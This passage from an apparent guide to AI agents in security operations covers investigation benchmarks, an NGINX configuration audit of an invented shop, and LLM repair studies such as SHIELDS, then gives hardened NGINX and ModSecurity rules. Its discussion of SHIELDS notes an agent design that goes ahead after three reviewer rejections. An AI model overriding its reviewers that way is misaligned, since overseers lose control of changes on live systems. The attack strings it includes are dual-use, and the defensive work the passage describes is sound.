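
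GPT-4o also judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers checked 163 of its evaluations by hand and found no mistakes, but their standard was lenient. An answer that listed two possible accounts could count as correct if one was right. An analyst might still find such an answer useful, but would have to investigate both accounts.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents dismiss or escalate alerts correctly, describes *ExCyTIn-Bench* as testing whether agents can answer investigation questions. A high reward therefore suggests that an agent can follow evidence through the logs, but not that it can put the events of a whole attack in order. The two skills are probably related, but an agent can answer many questions without finding the rest of the attack.

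The results of *ExCyTIn-Bench* and DiagChain are also not fully independent. Both use the eight incidents at Alpine Ski House, which supply 558 of DiagChain's 849 steps, so any peculiarity in those incidents affects both tests.

### Drawing the attack as a graph

In CyberClear, an agent receives logs but no alert or other clue, and produces a provenance graph. The graph shows the programs, accounts, files and network addresses in the attack, with arrows for actions such as one program starting another. It also includes a timeline with evidence and ATT&CK techniques.

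Of the 450 cases, 318 contain a single attack step and 132 contain several. To make the answer keys, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the events from the attackers' own logs and draw the graphs. GPT-4o then checked the graphs, and security experts reviewed those that passed. The agents see only the defenders' logs, so a key could include actions that left no trace there. The experts removed cases with too little evidence, which should reduce this problem.

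Agents write their graphs in DOT, a text format for describing graphs. The researchers measure whether the DOT code compiles and how closely it resembles the reference code. Neither test is good evidence of a correct investigation; for example, a graph that compiles can still describe the wrong attack.

They therefore also use GLM-5.2 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. It uses five measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The graph of a one-step attack gets three of the scores (Single, Detail and Scenario), and the graph of a longer attack gets four (all except Single):

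- **Single:** whether the agent correctly described the attack, in cases with one step.
- **Loose:** how well the agent described each step in longer attacks, regardless of order.
- **Strict:** how many steps the agent got right, in order, before its first mistake.
- **Detail:** how well the items in the graph, the arrows and details such as times and commands match the key.
- **Scenario:** whether the overall description matches the attack.

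If the agent gets the first *K* of *N* steps right and then makes a mistake, the Strict score is:

Strict = *K* / *N*

If it gets all the steps right but adds *U* unsupported actions at the end, the score is:

Strict = 2*N* / (2*N* + *U*)

Strict scoring is much harsher than DiagChain's ordering accuracy. GPT-5.5's account of the email fraud has its first mistake at the third of nine steps, so its Strict score would be 2/9, or 0.22, compared with an ordering accuracy of 0.94. An early mistake lowers the Strict score far more than a late one, even if both would mislead a defender equally.

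The Detail score combines three F1 scores:

Detail = 0.35 × items F1 + 0.45 × arrows F1 + 0.20 × details F1

Chen and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of two human experts and found correlations of about 0.94 for all five measures. This is good evidence that the judge ranks answers much as the experts do, but not that it gives the same scores, since a judge that always scored 0.1 too high would have the same correlation.

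With GPT-5.6 Terra as the model, three of the harnesses had these results:

| Score | OpenClaw, one agent | AgentScope-V2 | CyberProvenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Loose | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Detail | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Scenario | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

CyberProvenance, the researchers' own harness, scored highest here, but its lead over AgentScope-V2 was small on the Strict and Scenario measures. AgentScope-V2 and OpenClaw are general-purpose systems, as is DyLAN, which had the best Loose score in the full comparison, 0.77.

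CyberProvenance divides the investigation among three agents. The first reads the logs in chunks, stores evidence in a shared memory and draws an initial graph. The second tries to reproduce the suspected attack on isolated virtual machines, using ready-made tests for ATT&CK techniques, and records the resulting logs. The third compares the results with the graph and revises any steps that don't fit. The agents can repeat this until the graph, the original evidence and the reproduced attack agree.

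Removing the reproduction stage lowered the average of the five scores from 0.72 to 0.65. Removing the shared memory had a similar effect, while removing the revision stage lowered the average to 0.69. Reproducing attacks therefore seems to help, but it requires a suitable test. For example, a standard test for attacks on public websites would not reproduce the flaw in the shop's own download page. The agent would need a copy of the application and a test written for that flaw.

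### Longer chains and noisier logs

Agents generally did worse on longer attacks. In DiagChain, GPT-5.5 completed 61 per cent of the steps without a failure in medium chains (6 to 15 steps), but only 32 per cent in longer ones. For Qwen-3-32b, the figure fell from 42 to 6 per cent. In CyberClear, CyberProvenance with GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.87 on single-step attacks and 0.73 on the others.

Part of DiagChain's drop comes from its scoring rule. A step in a longer chain belongs to more pairs, so it is more likely to be in a wrong one. If 3 per cent of pairs were wrong at random, a step would have a 78 per cent chance of being in no wrong pairs in a nine-step chain, but only a 45 per cent chance in a 27-step chain. The same ordering accuracy can therefore produce very different failure rates, although these figures are only a rough guide because real errors come in clusters.

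The longer chains also come from different logs. Of the 36 cases with up to five steps, 33 are Linux attacks, while none of the 15 longest chains are. Liu and colleagues therefore caution against treating length as the cause of the difference. The relationship with length is less consistent in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, where the average reward across models fell from 0.35 for the shortest paths to 0.24 for paths of length five, then rose to 0.33 for length seven. *ExCyTIn-Bench* suggests that some long paths have shortcuts that are missing from the graph, and only 31 questions had length seven.

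Noise mainly makes evidence harder to find. GPT-5.5 missed all the evidence for 8 per cent of the steps in DiagChain's clean logs and 23 per cent in the raw logs, but it completed about 39 per cent of the steps without failure in both. Its ordering failures fell from 40 to 24 per cent, at least partly because a step it never found can't count as wrongly ordered. Qwen-3-32b's share of steps without failure, however, fell from 23 to 8 per cent.

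An experiment with GPT-4o in *ExCyTIn-Bench* suggests that the kind of log matters more than the length of time it covers. GPT-4o had an average reward of 0.459 with only the alert tables, 0.260 with the alerts and raw logs together, and 0.213 with the raw logs alone. Replacing the logs of each incident with the full 44-day history lowered the reward only from 0.260 to 0.248. The questions often include a time, so the agent could ignore most of the extra history. The experiment favoured the alerts, however, because the researchers had used them to write the questions.

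### Why the right order does not establish the cause

An agent can put every step in the right order and still be wrong about why the attack succeeded. DiagChain's ordering measure checks only the chronology. The links in *ExCyTIn-Bench* show that two alerts mention the same item, which does not prove that one caused the other. For example, an attacker and an employee may use the same account on the same day.

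Even the order of events can be uncertain when each step is an alert, because detection rules may run at intervals and an alert can appear some time after the activity that triggered it. In the email fraud, GPT-5.5 put the password guessing before the suspicious logins, which is a natural order for such an attack. The answer key reverses the two, but it may list them in the order of the alerts rather than of the attacker's actions.

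CyberClear comes closest to testing causes, because many of its arrows represent operations that the computer recorded. In one case, the program python3 started a command shell, bash. The shell then ran stty, which changes terminal settings, and chmod, which changed a file's permissions. AgentVerse, a general-purpose system, drew an arrow from python3 directly to stty and another from stty to chmod. The audit log shows that bash started both programs, so the attacker could still have run chmod if a defender had blocked stty. On a timeline, though, AgentVerse's links could look plausible.

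An access log does not record whether one request caused another, so an agent needs other evidence, such as the shop account name that appeared only in the stolen staff file.

Reproducing an attack can provide further evidence. CyberProvenance restarts its virtual machines from a saved state and checks whether later steps can use what earlier ones produced. If they can, the attack could have worked that way, but the attacker may have used another route. A stronger test would repeat the attack without the suspected cause. If a later step still works, fixing that cause alone will not prevent that step.

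## Auditing the configuration and closing compliance gaps

An attack chain describes what the attacker did. In a configuration audit, a person or an agent looks for the settings that allowed it by checking the server against a baseline and listing the compliance gaps, which are the settings and practices that fall short. Some of these gaps will have played no part in the break-in, and the baseline will not cover every cause of it, so the defender needs both the chain and the audit to decide what to fix.

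### Choosing a baseline

The shop runs Apache, but the example below translates its settings into NGINX, which has two recent baselines that differ in useful ways. The first is a CIS benchmark. *CIS NGINX Benchmark* (2019), an entry in NIST's public catalogue of checklists, describes the edition for NGINX 1.14.0, and CIS has since released version 3.0.0 of the benchmark. The second is the *F5 NGINX Security Technical Implementation Guide* (STIG, 2026) from DISA, the US defence agency that writes the STIGs. It has 32 rules, each with a check, a fix and a severity.

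CIS sorts its items into Level 1, the basic settings, and Level 2, for sites that need more protection. *CIS NGINX v3.0.0 L2 Webserver*, a list from the security scanner company Tenable, puts address filters and request limits in Level 2. An auditor who used only Level 1 would not check whether the whole internet can reach the shop's staff pages.

DISA wrote its rules for military systems. They require support for government identity cards and a banner telling users that the government monitors them. The shop would have to mark such rules as not applicable.

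The baselines also differ on Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts traffic between browser and server. DISA requires version 1.2 or later. CIS 3.0.0 allows only version 1.3, because administrators can still set up 1.2 with weak encryption, as Tenable's *4.1.4 Ensure only modern TLS protocols are used* explains. A server that offers both versions passes DISA's check but fails the CIS one. The shop could lose some customers under the stricter rule. Tenable's *4.1.5 Disable weak ciphers* warns that the rule shuts out phones running Android versions before 10 or iOS versions before 12.2.

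### Reading the settings the server loads

The main NGINX configuration file, `nginx.conf`, usually pulls in others through `include` lines, so an auditor who reads only that file can miss important settings. NGINX's *Command-line parameters* describes the `-T` option, which tests the configuration and prints all of it. Most of DISA's checks start with this option.

The same problem affects repairs. Tenable's suggested command for the TLS item edits only `nginx.conf`, and Tenable warns that other files may need attention. If the shop's settings are in `shop.conf`, the command will finish without an error and leave the shop's TLS versions unchanged.

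A missing line can also be a gap, because NGINX then uses its default. NGINX enabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default until version 1.27.3, according to Kandaurov's release announcement. A configuration that doesn't set the TLS versions may therefore be unsafe on an older version of NGINX and safe on a newer one. DISA records a finding in both cases. Its guide explains, for the session timeout, that a default that is safe today may change in a later version.

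The `-T` option reads the files on disk. If an administrator has edited a file without reloading NGINX, the running server still uses the old settings. The operating system's encryption library may also block TLS 1.0 even though NGINX allows it. The auditor should therefore also test the server from outside, for example by trying to connect with TLS 1.0 and requesting a staff page from an unfamiliar address.

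After a break-in, the auditor also needs to know how the server was configured at the time. The shop should copy the current configuration files before anyone starts repairs, and compare them with a backup from before 14 September.

### Six gaps in the shop's configuration

This is the invented `shop.conf`, with line numbers added. Nobody has changed it since the attack, and the other files contain nothing relevant. Each `location` block holds the settings for a group of web addresses.

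```
 1  server {
 2      listen 443 ssl;
 3      server_name shop.example;
 4      root /srv/shop/public;
 5      ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/ssl/shop.crt;
 6      ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/ssl/shop.key;
 7      ssl_protocols TLSv1 TLSv1.1 TLSv1.2;
 8      add_header X-Frame-Options "SAMEORIGIN" always;
 9      add_header X-Content-Type-Options "nosniff" always;
10      location / { try_files $uri /index.php?$args; }
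11      location /staff/ {
12          allow all;   # temporary, for home working
13          try_files $uri /index.php?$args;
14      }
15      location /media/ { autoindex on; }
16      location ~ \.php$ {
17          add_header Cache-Control "no-cache";
18          include fastcgi.conf;
19          fastcgi_pass unix:/run/php/php-fpm.sock;
20      }
21  }
```

| Gap | Lines | Requirement | Part in the attack |
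|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts run in the upload folder | 15–20 | STIG V-278398 (in its title, not its check) | Let the attacker run `badge.php` |
| Staff pages open to every address | 12 | CIS 3.0.0, item 5.1.1; STIG V-278398 | Let the attacker reach the upload page |
| No request limit on the login page | Missing | CIS 3.0.0, item 5.2.5; STIG V-278404 | Probably none, because the attacker made only three attempts |
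| Outdated TLS versions | 7 | CIS 3.0.0, item 4.1.4; STIG V-278381 | None |
| Directory listing | 15 | CIS 2.1.0, item 2.1.4 | None |
| Security headers missing from the shop's pages | 8, 9, 17 | CIS 2.1.0, items 5.3.1 and 5.3.2 | None |

Line 16 sends every address ending in `.php` to the program that runs PHP scripts. The shop needs this for its own `index.php`, but the rule has no exception for `/media/`, where staff uploads go. NGINX gives the pattern in line 16 priority over the plain folder name in line 15, so the server ran `badge.php` instead of sending the file to the attacker as text.

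Line 12 accepts visitors to the staff pages from any IP address. If the shop had limited `/staff/` to its office's IP addresses, the attacker could still have logged in as `mhale` on the public login page, but NGINX would have refused the upload.

Tenable's *5.2.5 Ensure rate limits by IP address are set* gives an example that limits the login page to an average of one request per second, with short bursts allowed. The attacker sent three requests in 13 seconds, well within that limit. The limit would slow an automated attack but still allow 86,400 guesses a day from a single address. The shop would also need a limit on failed logins per account, which belongs in the application.

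Outdated TLS encryption makes traffic easier to intercept, but the access log contains no sign that the attacker did this. The gap may still be urgent for other reasons. According to Tenable, since June 2018 the payment-card industry's security standard has ruled out TLS 1.0 for applications that process card numbers.

**Directory listing.** With `autoindex on`, anyone who requests `/media/` gets a list of its files. Tenable's *2.1.4 Ensure the autoindex module is disabled* notes that this can reveal files nobody meant to publish. The attacker never requested the list and didn't need it, because they had just uploaded the script themselves.

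**Security headers.** NGINX drops the headers set in lines 8 and 9 from every page that PHP produces, which is nearly the whole shop. These headers tell browsers not to display the shop inside another site's page and not to guess the type of a file. NGINX's *Module ngx_http_headers_module* explains that a block inherits `add_header` lines only if it has none of its own, and the PHP block has one at line 17. An auditor who searched the file for the header names would find them and wrongly record a pass.

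The audit also missed the double decoding that let the attacker read the staff file. That flaw is in the shop's application, not the server's settings, so closing all six gaps would not fix it.

### Judging exceptions, ranking the gaps and recording the evidence

Sometimes an organisation has a good reason for leaving a gap open. According to the comment in line 12, employees who work from home need the staff pages. But the comment does not record who approved the exception or when it ends, and anyone who can edit the file can write a comment. An agent should report the gap along with the comment and ask a person to decide. Allowing access only from the office would stop employees from using the pages at home, so the shop might have them connect through the office network instead. CIS treats exceptions as temporary. If a server behind NGINX needs an older TLS version, for instance, the administrator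 may allow that version but should plan to remove it.

The severity labels in a baseline are a poor guide to what the shop should fix first. DISA rates only two of its 32 rules as high severity, those on TLS versions and on sending logs to a central server, so an agent that followed the labels would fix TLS before the upload folder. Based on the attack chain, the shop should first block script execution in the upload folder, because it turned one stolen login into control of the server and the shop does not need scripts there. The staff pages come next, then the login limit and TLS, while the directory listing and the headers can wait a few days. The order should also reflect how much each repair could disrupt the site. Tenable calls an aggressive limit on the whole site "extremely dangerous", because many customers can share one address.

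For each gap, the auditor records the requirement, the faulty or missing line, the test result, the date and the decision. An exception also needs a named owner and an end date. The record must give the baseline version, because CIS renumbers its items. In Tenable's *CIS NGINX Benchmark v2.1.0 L1 Webserver*, item 5.3.2 covers the header that stops browsers guessing file types, but in version 3.0.0 it covers the Content Security Policy, which controls where a page may load scripts from.

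### When the gap is a missing policy

A compliance gap can be technical (a wrong setting) or organisational (a missing policy, role or procedure). An organisational gap can make a technical check impossible to finish. For example, DISA's check on address filters requires comparing them with the organisation's policy. If the shop has never decided who may use the staff pages and from where, there is no policy to compare line 12 with. An agent can edit the line in seconds, but the shop's owner has to decide who gets access.

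Auditors find organisational gaps by comparing written policies with a standard. In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models can do this with ISO 27002:2022, an international standard with 93 security controls. They obtained three real sets of policy documents, along with certified auditors' verdicts on every control. For each control, software selected the most relevant passages, normally five, and asked a model whether the policy covered the requirement.

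The eight open models each had at most 14 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, so an organisation could use them without sending its policies to anyone. With 12 ways of choosing passages, the test required 8 × 12 × 3 × 93 = 26,784 evaluations.

The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, agreed with the auditors in up to 80.65 per cent of cases. With a less suitable way of choosing passages, this fell to 75.62 per cent. Even the higher figure is less impressive than it looks. The auditors had found that 169 of the 279 controls conformed, including all 93 in one set, so a model that always answered "conforms" would have agreed with them 61 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

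kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Granite 4.1 8B scored 0.528. Mistral 7B agreed with the auditors in 65.59 per cent of cases but scored only 0.109. Negi and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of conforming controls that a model correctly identifies and the share of gaps that it correctly identifies. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Granite 4.1 8B reached 75.0 per cent, while four of the eight models scored below 60 per cent.

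Some of the errors would mislead a reader who did not check the documents. The prompt contained both the requirement and passages from the policy, and many models confused the two. Gemma 3n, for example, reported that a policy mentioned data masking when only the requirement did. The models' confidence scores did not help either, because they mostly repeated the verdict. In the answers that Negi and colleagues examined, every verdict of non-conformity had a confidence of 30, and most verdicts of conformity had 90 or 95.

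Larger models might do better, but no model that reads only documents can check whether the server follows them. A policy can require administrators to restrict the staff pages while line 12 of the configuration leaves them open. Negi and colleagues therefore use "conformity" to mean only that the documents cover a control.

### What fixed rules can check and what a model can add

Administrators usually check settings with a scanner that applies fixed rules. OpenSCAP, a free scanner, runs a coded test for each item on a checklist and gives the same result every time if the machine has not changed. It can also generate scripts that fix known problems. But *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a fix fails, OpenSCAP can only report the failure, not work out the reason or try something else.

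A model may be unnecessary where a good rule exists. Gixy, a scanner for NGINX, has a rule that detects the shop's missing headers instantly and for free. The rule's documentation, GetPageSpeed's *add header redefinition*, also lists several repairs, such as repeating the lost headers in the inner block.

This shop's administrators work under `/staff/`, and its uploads go to `/media/`. A general rule can't include such site-specific details, but a model can infer them from the configuration, the application and the attack chain. A model can also identify checks that don't fully test what their rule requires. The title of STIG rule V-278398 requires NGINX to run only authorised programs, but the check tests only which client addresses NGINX accepts. The shop could pass the check by restricting those addresses and still run any script in the upload folder.

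Baselines also contain plain mistakes, and an agent that copies their sample fixes will copy the mistakes. DISA's sample log format lacks three fields that the accompanying check requires, including the request identifier. Its sample request limit refers to a memory zone called `one` that it never defines, so NGINX would refuse to load the configuration. Another rule caps encrypted sessions at 15 minutes, but the fix gives the value as "15 or less", and NGINX reads a plain 15 as seconds. A careful model could catch all three mistakes, and a test of the new configuration would catch the undefined zone.

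Models can also invent requirements, often by attributing a real one to the wrong guide. *APWS AT 000620*, a STIG rule for the NGINX server inside Automation Controller, requires administrators to switch off directory listing. DISA's general NGINX guide has no such rule. An agent that reported the shop's directory listing as a breach of the general guide would give good advice with a false citation, and an outside auditor could reject the finding. The harness can prevent this by checking that each item number exists in the chosen version of the baseline and that each quoted line appears in the configuration.

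### Repairs to other kinds of configuration

*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) gave five models 13,495 faults to correct in configurations for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. When the prompt included the type of fault along with the file, all five models corrected more than 80 per cent of the faults, and output that software could not read almost disappeared. This suggests using a scanner to find and name the fault and a model to write the repair.

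*LLMSecConfig* (2025) divides the work in this way. On 1,000 Kubernetes configurations, Mistral Large 2 had a pass rate of 94.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 40.2 per cent. Yet 99.8 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's files loaded without an error, so a file that loads may still contain the original fault. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Repairs are harder when settings depend on one another. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on faults in computer networks. The models rarely fixed everything and often broke something that had worked before. The best models nearly always did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the faulty files. The shop's missing headers are a small example of settings that depend on one another, since the fault in line 17 makes sense only when read with lines 8 and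 9. An agent repairing a web server should probably get the full output of `nginx -T`, which is usually short enough to fit in its context window.

### Scanning, fixing and scanning again

SHIELDS, which Hamara and colleagues published in June 2026, automates the whole cycle for operating systems. It connects to a Linux machine, finds departures from a STIG with OpenSCAP and tries to fix them one at a time. Four agents share the work:

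1. The Triage Agent decides whether a finding is safe to fix automatically. A fixed filter first removes findings about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting.
2. The Remedy Agent proposes a fix. It can run commands and read and write files.
3. The Review Agent judges whether the fix would solve the problem.
4. The QA Agent judges whether the fix could harm the system.

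If both reviewers approve, the Remedy Agent applies the fix and OpenSCAP rechecks that finding. If a reviewer objects or the check fails, the Remedy Agent receives the reasons and tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total. At the end, SHIELDS turns the successful fixes into a script that administrators can run on other machines.

Hamara and colleagues tested six models on three virtual machines, which had about 25, 80 and 250 findings in the initial scan. The table shows how many findings each model had fixed after three passes.

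| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 13 | 32 of 60 | 110 of 150 |
| Mercury 2 | 3 of 12 | 31 of 59 | 108 of 150 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 18 | 24 of 62 | 89 of 150 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1 of 13 | 26 of 60 | 48 of 150 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4 of 13 | 18 of 59 | 39 of 150 |
| Trinity Large | 4 of 11 | 22 of 61 | 37 of 150 |

The 73 per cent reported in the paper's summary is the best result, 110 fixes out of 150 findings on the large machine. The initial scan found about 250 problems, and 110 fixes would be 44 per cent of those. The results list exactly 150 findings for every model, so the number looks more like a fixed cap than the outcome of triage. On the small machine, no model fixed more than 36 per cent. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the larger machines had more easy findings, such as wrong file permissions and outdated packages.

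Larger models did not always rank higher. Trinity Large has almost 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but fixed fewer than half as many findings on the large machine. Hamara and colleagues think skill in using tools matters more than size, because the Remedy Agent has to gather a lot of information about the machine before it can fix anything.

Most fixes came on the first pass, but the gain from later passes varied by model. On the large machine, gpt-oss-120b had fixed 98 findings after the first pass and 110 after the third. Later passes raised Nemotron 3 Super's total from 10 to 39, and Trinity Large's only from 33 to 37. The experiment did not include OpenSCAP's ready-made fixes as a comparison, so it cannot show how many of the 110 findings that gpt-oss-120b fixed needed a language model.

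A passed scan shows only that a setting has the required value. The QA Agent is instructed to confirm that critical services are running, and its instructions list remote login, auditing and the firewall, but not any website the machine may host. If an agent closed the shop's script gap by deleting lines 16 to 20, `badge.php` would no longer run, but the shop's own `index.php` would stop running too. The shop would then be offline, even though every service listed in the instructions was still running.

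The reviewers also have less power than the design suggests, because the Remedy Agent is instructed to go ahead with its best plan if they have rejected three versions. This is harmless on a test machine that researchers can reset, but on a live server three rejections would be a good reason to stop and ask a person. As future work, Hamara and colleagues list a formal way to undo changes and reviewers that take the machine's own software into account.

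For the shop, a check after each repair would therefore have to include ordinary use as well as the scan. Customers should still be able to open a product page and log in, and an employee working from home should still be able to upload a photograph that then appears on the site.

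## Writing server and firewall rules, and testing them

After a break-in, a site often needs both a repair to the flaw that the attacker used and a filter that blocks requests like the attacker's. An administrator can add the filter within an hour, but a change to the application may take days to write and test. A filter that shields an unrepaired flaw is called a virtual patch. Betarte, Giménez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* that virtual patches are useful when an application cannot go offline for repair or when nobody has its source code.

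### Removing the cause or blocking the symptom

| Attack on the shop | Removes the cause | Only blocks the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Check where the requested file really is before sending it | Reject suspicious file names |
| Database injection | Keep the visitor's input separate from the query | Reject requests that contain query language |
| Stolen or guessed password | Require a second factor; limit failed logins per account | Block 203.0.113.50 |
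| Uploaded script | Run no scripts except the shop's own | Reject uploads whose names end in `.php` |

The difference is clearest for injection. These are two ways of looking up a product in PHP:

```
$db->query("SELECT * FROM products WHERE id = " . $_GET['id']);

$q = $db->prepare("SELECT * FROM products WHERE id = ?");
$q->execute([$_GET['id']]);
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into the query, so `42 OR 1=1` changes what the query means. The other two lines keep the text separate from the query, so the database treats everything the visitor sent as a single value. MySQL, for example, would read that value as 42 and return the ordinary product page. The shop returned its ordinary page to both injection attempts, so it probably already uses a safe query there, but the defender should check its other pages. An agent that checks them has to understand the code. *Self-Evolving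 Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses two nearly identical programs, one safe and one vulnerable, to show that a detector that flags every database call near visitor input will wrongly report the safe one.

A WAF has to detect an injection by its wording, and it misses some. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a test in which a scanner sent 901 malicious inputs to a deliberately vulnerable application. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source WAF, missed 109 of them with its default rules. Some of the 109 might have failed anyway, but a safe query would have made all of them harmless.

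To prevent the path traversal, the download page can check the file's final location instead of the name the visitor sent:

```
$base = realpath('/srv/shop/public/downloads');
$path = realpath($base . '/' . $_GET['file']);
if ($path === false || !str_starts_with($path, $base . '/')) {
    http_response_code(404);
    exit;
}
readfile($path);
```

`realpath` resolves every `..` and returns the file's true location, or `false` if the file does not exist. The program refuses any file outside the download folder, and its last line sends the same file that the program checked. A filter for `../` could have missed the attacker's double-encoded request.

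Blocking 203.0.113.50 would do little, because the attacker can switch to another address. A limit on login attempts would have allowed all three attempts. A second factor, such as a code from the employee's phone, would probably have stopped the login, because the password alone would not have opened the account.

### The corrected NGINX settings

This version of `shop.conf` closes the six gaps from the audit. NGINX loads the file inside its `http` block, where lines 1 and 2 have to be.

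```
 1  map $request_method $login_key { default ""; POST $binary_remote_addr; }
 2  limit_req_zone $login_key zone=login:10m rate=5r/m;
 3  server {
 4      listen 443 ssl;
 5      server_name shop.example;
 6      root /srv/shop/public;
 7      ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/ssl/shop.crt;
 8      ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/ssl/shop.key;
 9      ssl_protocols TLSv1.2 TLSv1.3;
10      add_header X-Frame-Options "SAMEORIGIN" always;
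11      add_header X-Content-Type-Options "nosniff" always;
12      location / { try_files $uri /index.php?$args; }
13      location /login {
14          limit_req zone=login burst=5 nodelay;
15          limit_req_status 429;
16          try_files $uri /index.php?$args;
17      }
18      location /staff/ {
19          allow 192.0.2.0/24;
20          deny all;
21          try_files $uri /index.php?$args;
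22      }
23      location /media/ { autoindex off; }
24      location = /index.php {
25          add_header X-Frame-Options "SAMEORIGIN" always;
26          add_header X-Content-Type-Options "nosniff" always;
27          add_header Cache-Control "no-cache";
28          include fastcgi.conf;
29          fastcgi_pass unix:/run/php/php-fpm.sock;
30      }
31      location ^~ /index.php/ { return 404; }
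32      location ~ \.php$ { return 404; }
33  }
```

| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set `$login_key` to the client's address for POST requests and leave it empty for others, so viewing the login form does not count as a guess |
| 2 | Create a 10-megabyte table called `login`, with room for about 80,000 addresses, and allow each address five requests a minute |
| 3, 33 | Begin and end the shop's settings |
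| 4–8 | Accept encrypted connections on port 443, name the site and its public folder, and load its certificate and private key |
| 9 | Allow only TLS 1.2 and 1.3 |
| 10–11 | Set the two security headers, including on error pages (`always`) |
| 12 | Send the visitor a file if it exists, and pass all other requests to `index.php` |
| 13–17 | Apply the limit to the login page, with a burst of five that NGINX does not delay; answer any further requests with code 429, "too many requests"; pass the rest to `index.php` |
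| 18–22 | Admit only the office's addresses to the staff pages |
| 23 | Switch off the directory listing |
| 24–30 | Run `index.php` through the PHP program, and repeat the security headers beside the caching header so that NGINX does not drop them |
| 31 | Refuse addresses such as `/index.php/staff/upload`, which some applications treat as `/staff/upload` and which would otherwise avoid the check in lines 19 and 20 |
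| 32 | Refuse every other script, including any in `/media/` |

Line 9 satisfies DISA's guide but not CIS 3.0.0, because the shop keeps TLS 1.2 for customers with older phones. Employees who work from home now have to connect through the office network.

### A ModSecurity rule for the download page

None of these settings corrects the double decoding. Until the new PHP code is ready, the shop can use this rule as a virtual patch:

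```
1  SecRule ARGS:file "!@rx ^[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.pdf$" \
2      "id:10001,\
3      phase:2,\
4      t:none,\
5      deny,\
6      status:403,\
7      log,\
8      msg:'Unexpected file name in download request'"
```

Line 1 checks whether the value of each parameter called `file` consists of letters, digits, underscores or hyphens, followed by `.pdf`. The exclamation mark reverses the test, so the rule applies to values that do not match. The backslashes continue the rule onto the next line. Line 2 gives the rule a unique number. Line 3 makes ModSecurity wait until it has read the request body, because a visitor could put the parameter there. Line 4 prevents any decoding beyond the one round ModSecurity has already done. Lines 5 and 6 refuse the request with code 403, and lines 7 and 8 record the refusal with a short explanation.

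The rule blocks both of the attacker's traversal requests. After one round of decoding, the first contains slashes and the second still contains percent signs, and the pattern allows neither. Because the rule allows only the kind of file name the shop uses, it does not need a list of every way to write `../`. The rule is suitable only if no page other than the download page uses a parameter called `file` and every catalogue is a PDF with a simple name.

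To use the rule with NGINX, the administrator installs the ModSecurity add-on and adds two lines to the `server` block. One is `modsecurity on;` and the other is `modsecurity_rules_file` followed by the path to the rule file.

### How the Core Rule Set adds up points

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of general rules for ModSecurity and similar filters. Most of its rules do not block anything by themselves. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to the request's score according to its severity:

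score = 5 × critical matches + 4 × error matches + 3 × warning matches + 2 × notice matches

After checking the request, the WAF blocks it if the score has reached the threshold, which is 5 by default. A request with only one notice scores 2 and passes. One critical match is enough to block a request, and so are a warning and a notice together. The WAF scores the server's response separately, with a threshold of 4.

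A higher threshold reduces false alarms but weakens protection most against attacks that few rules detect. More than 50 rules cover database injection, so a real injection can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer attack may match only one rule and score 5, so it would get through with a threshold of 10. OWASP CRS therefore advises administrators to raise the threshold only temporarily, while they correct rules that block normal requests. The netnea tutorial *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* starts with a threshold of 10,000, which in practice blocks nothing.

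Administrators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", each of which adds stricter rules to those of the level below. Version 4 of CRS keeps the points and threshold settings of version 3. According to OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026), version 4 changes how the WAF accumulates and reports scores, because the total in version 3 did not show which levels had contributed to it. With early blocking, another option, the WAF can refuse a request before reading its body. This saves time, but the log then omits anything the rules would have found in the body, which an investigator may need later.

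The points are rough estimates of danger, and researchers have tried to improve them. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tested CRS on 5,000 injections and 5,000 harmless queries, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. CRS caught 92.5 per cent of the injections at level 1 but only 68.55 per cent at level 4, because the stricter rules also matched harmless queries. Using machine learning to set each rule's weight raised detection at level 4 to about 99 per cent. The weights were learned from the same data collection as the test queries, so another site might gain less. A 1 per cent false-positive rate would also be too high for many sites, since it would block 10,000 of every million normal requests.

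Rules also take time to run. *Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026), a study from ETH Zürich, found that ModSecurity with CRS added an average of 4.6 milliseconds to each request and made the test service more than six times slower. With every rule duplicated, the delay was 10.2 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from tracking the rules' variables and settings, and less than a tenth came from pattern matching. The test service only echoed requests back, so the slowdown would be much less noticeable on a shop page that takes 200 milliseconds to produce. But on a site with 1,000 requests a second, the extra work could occupy almost five processor cores.

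### Six hundred guesses against a limit of five a minute

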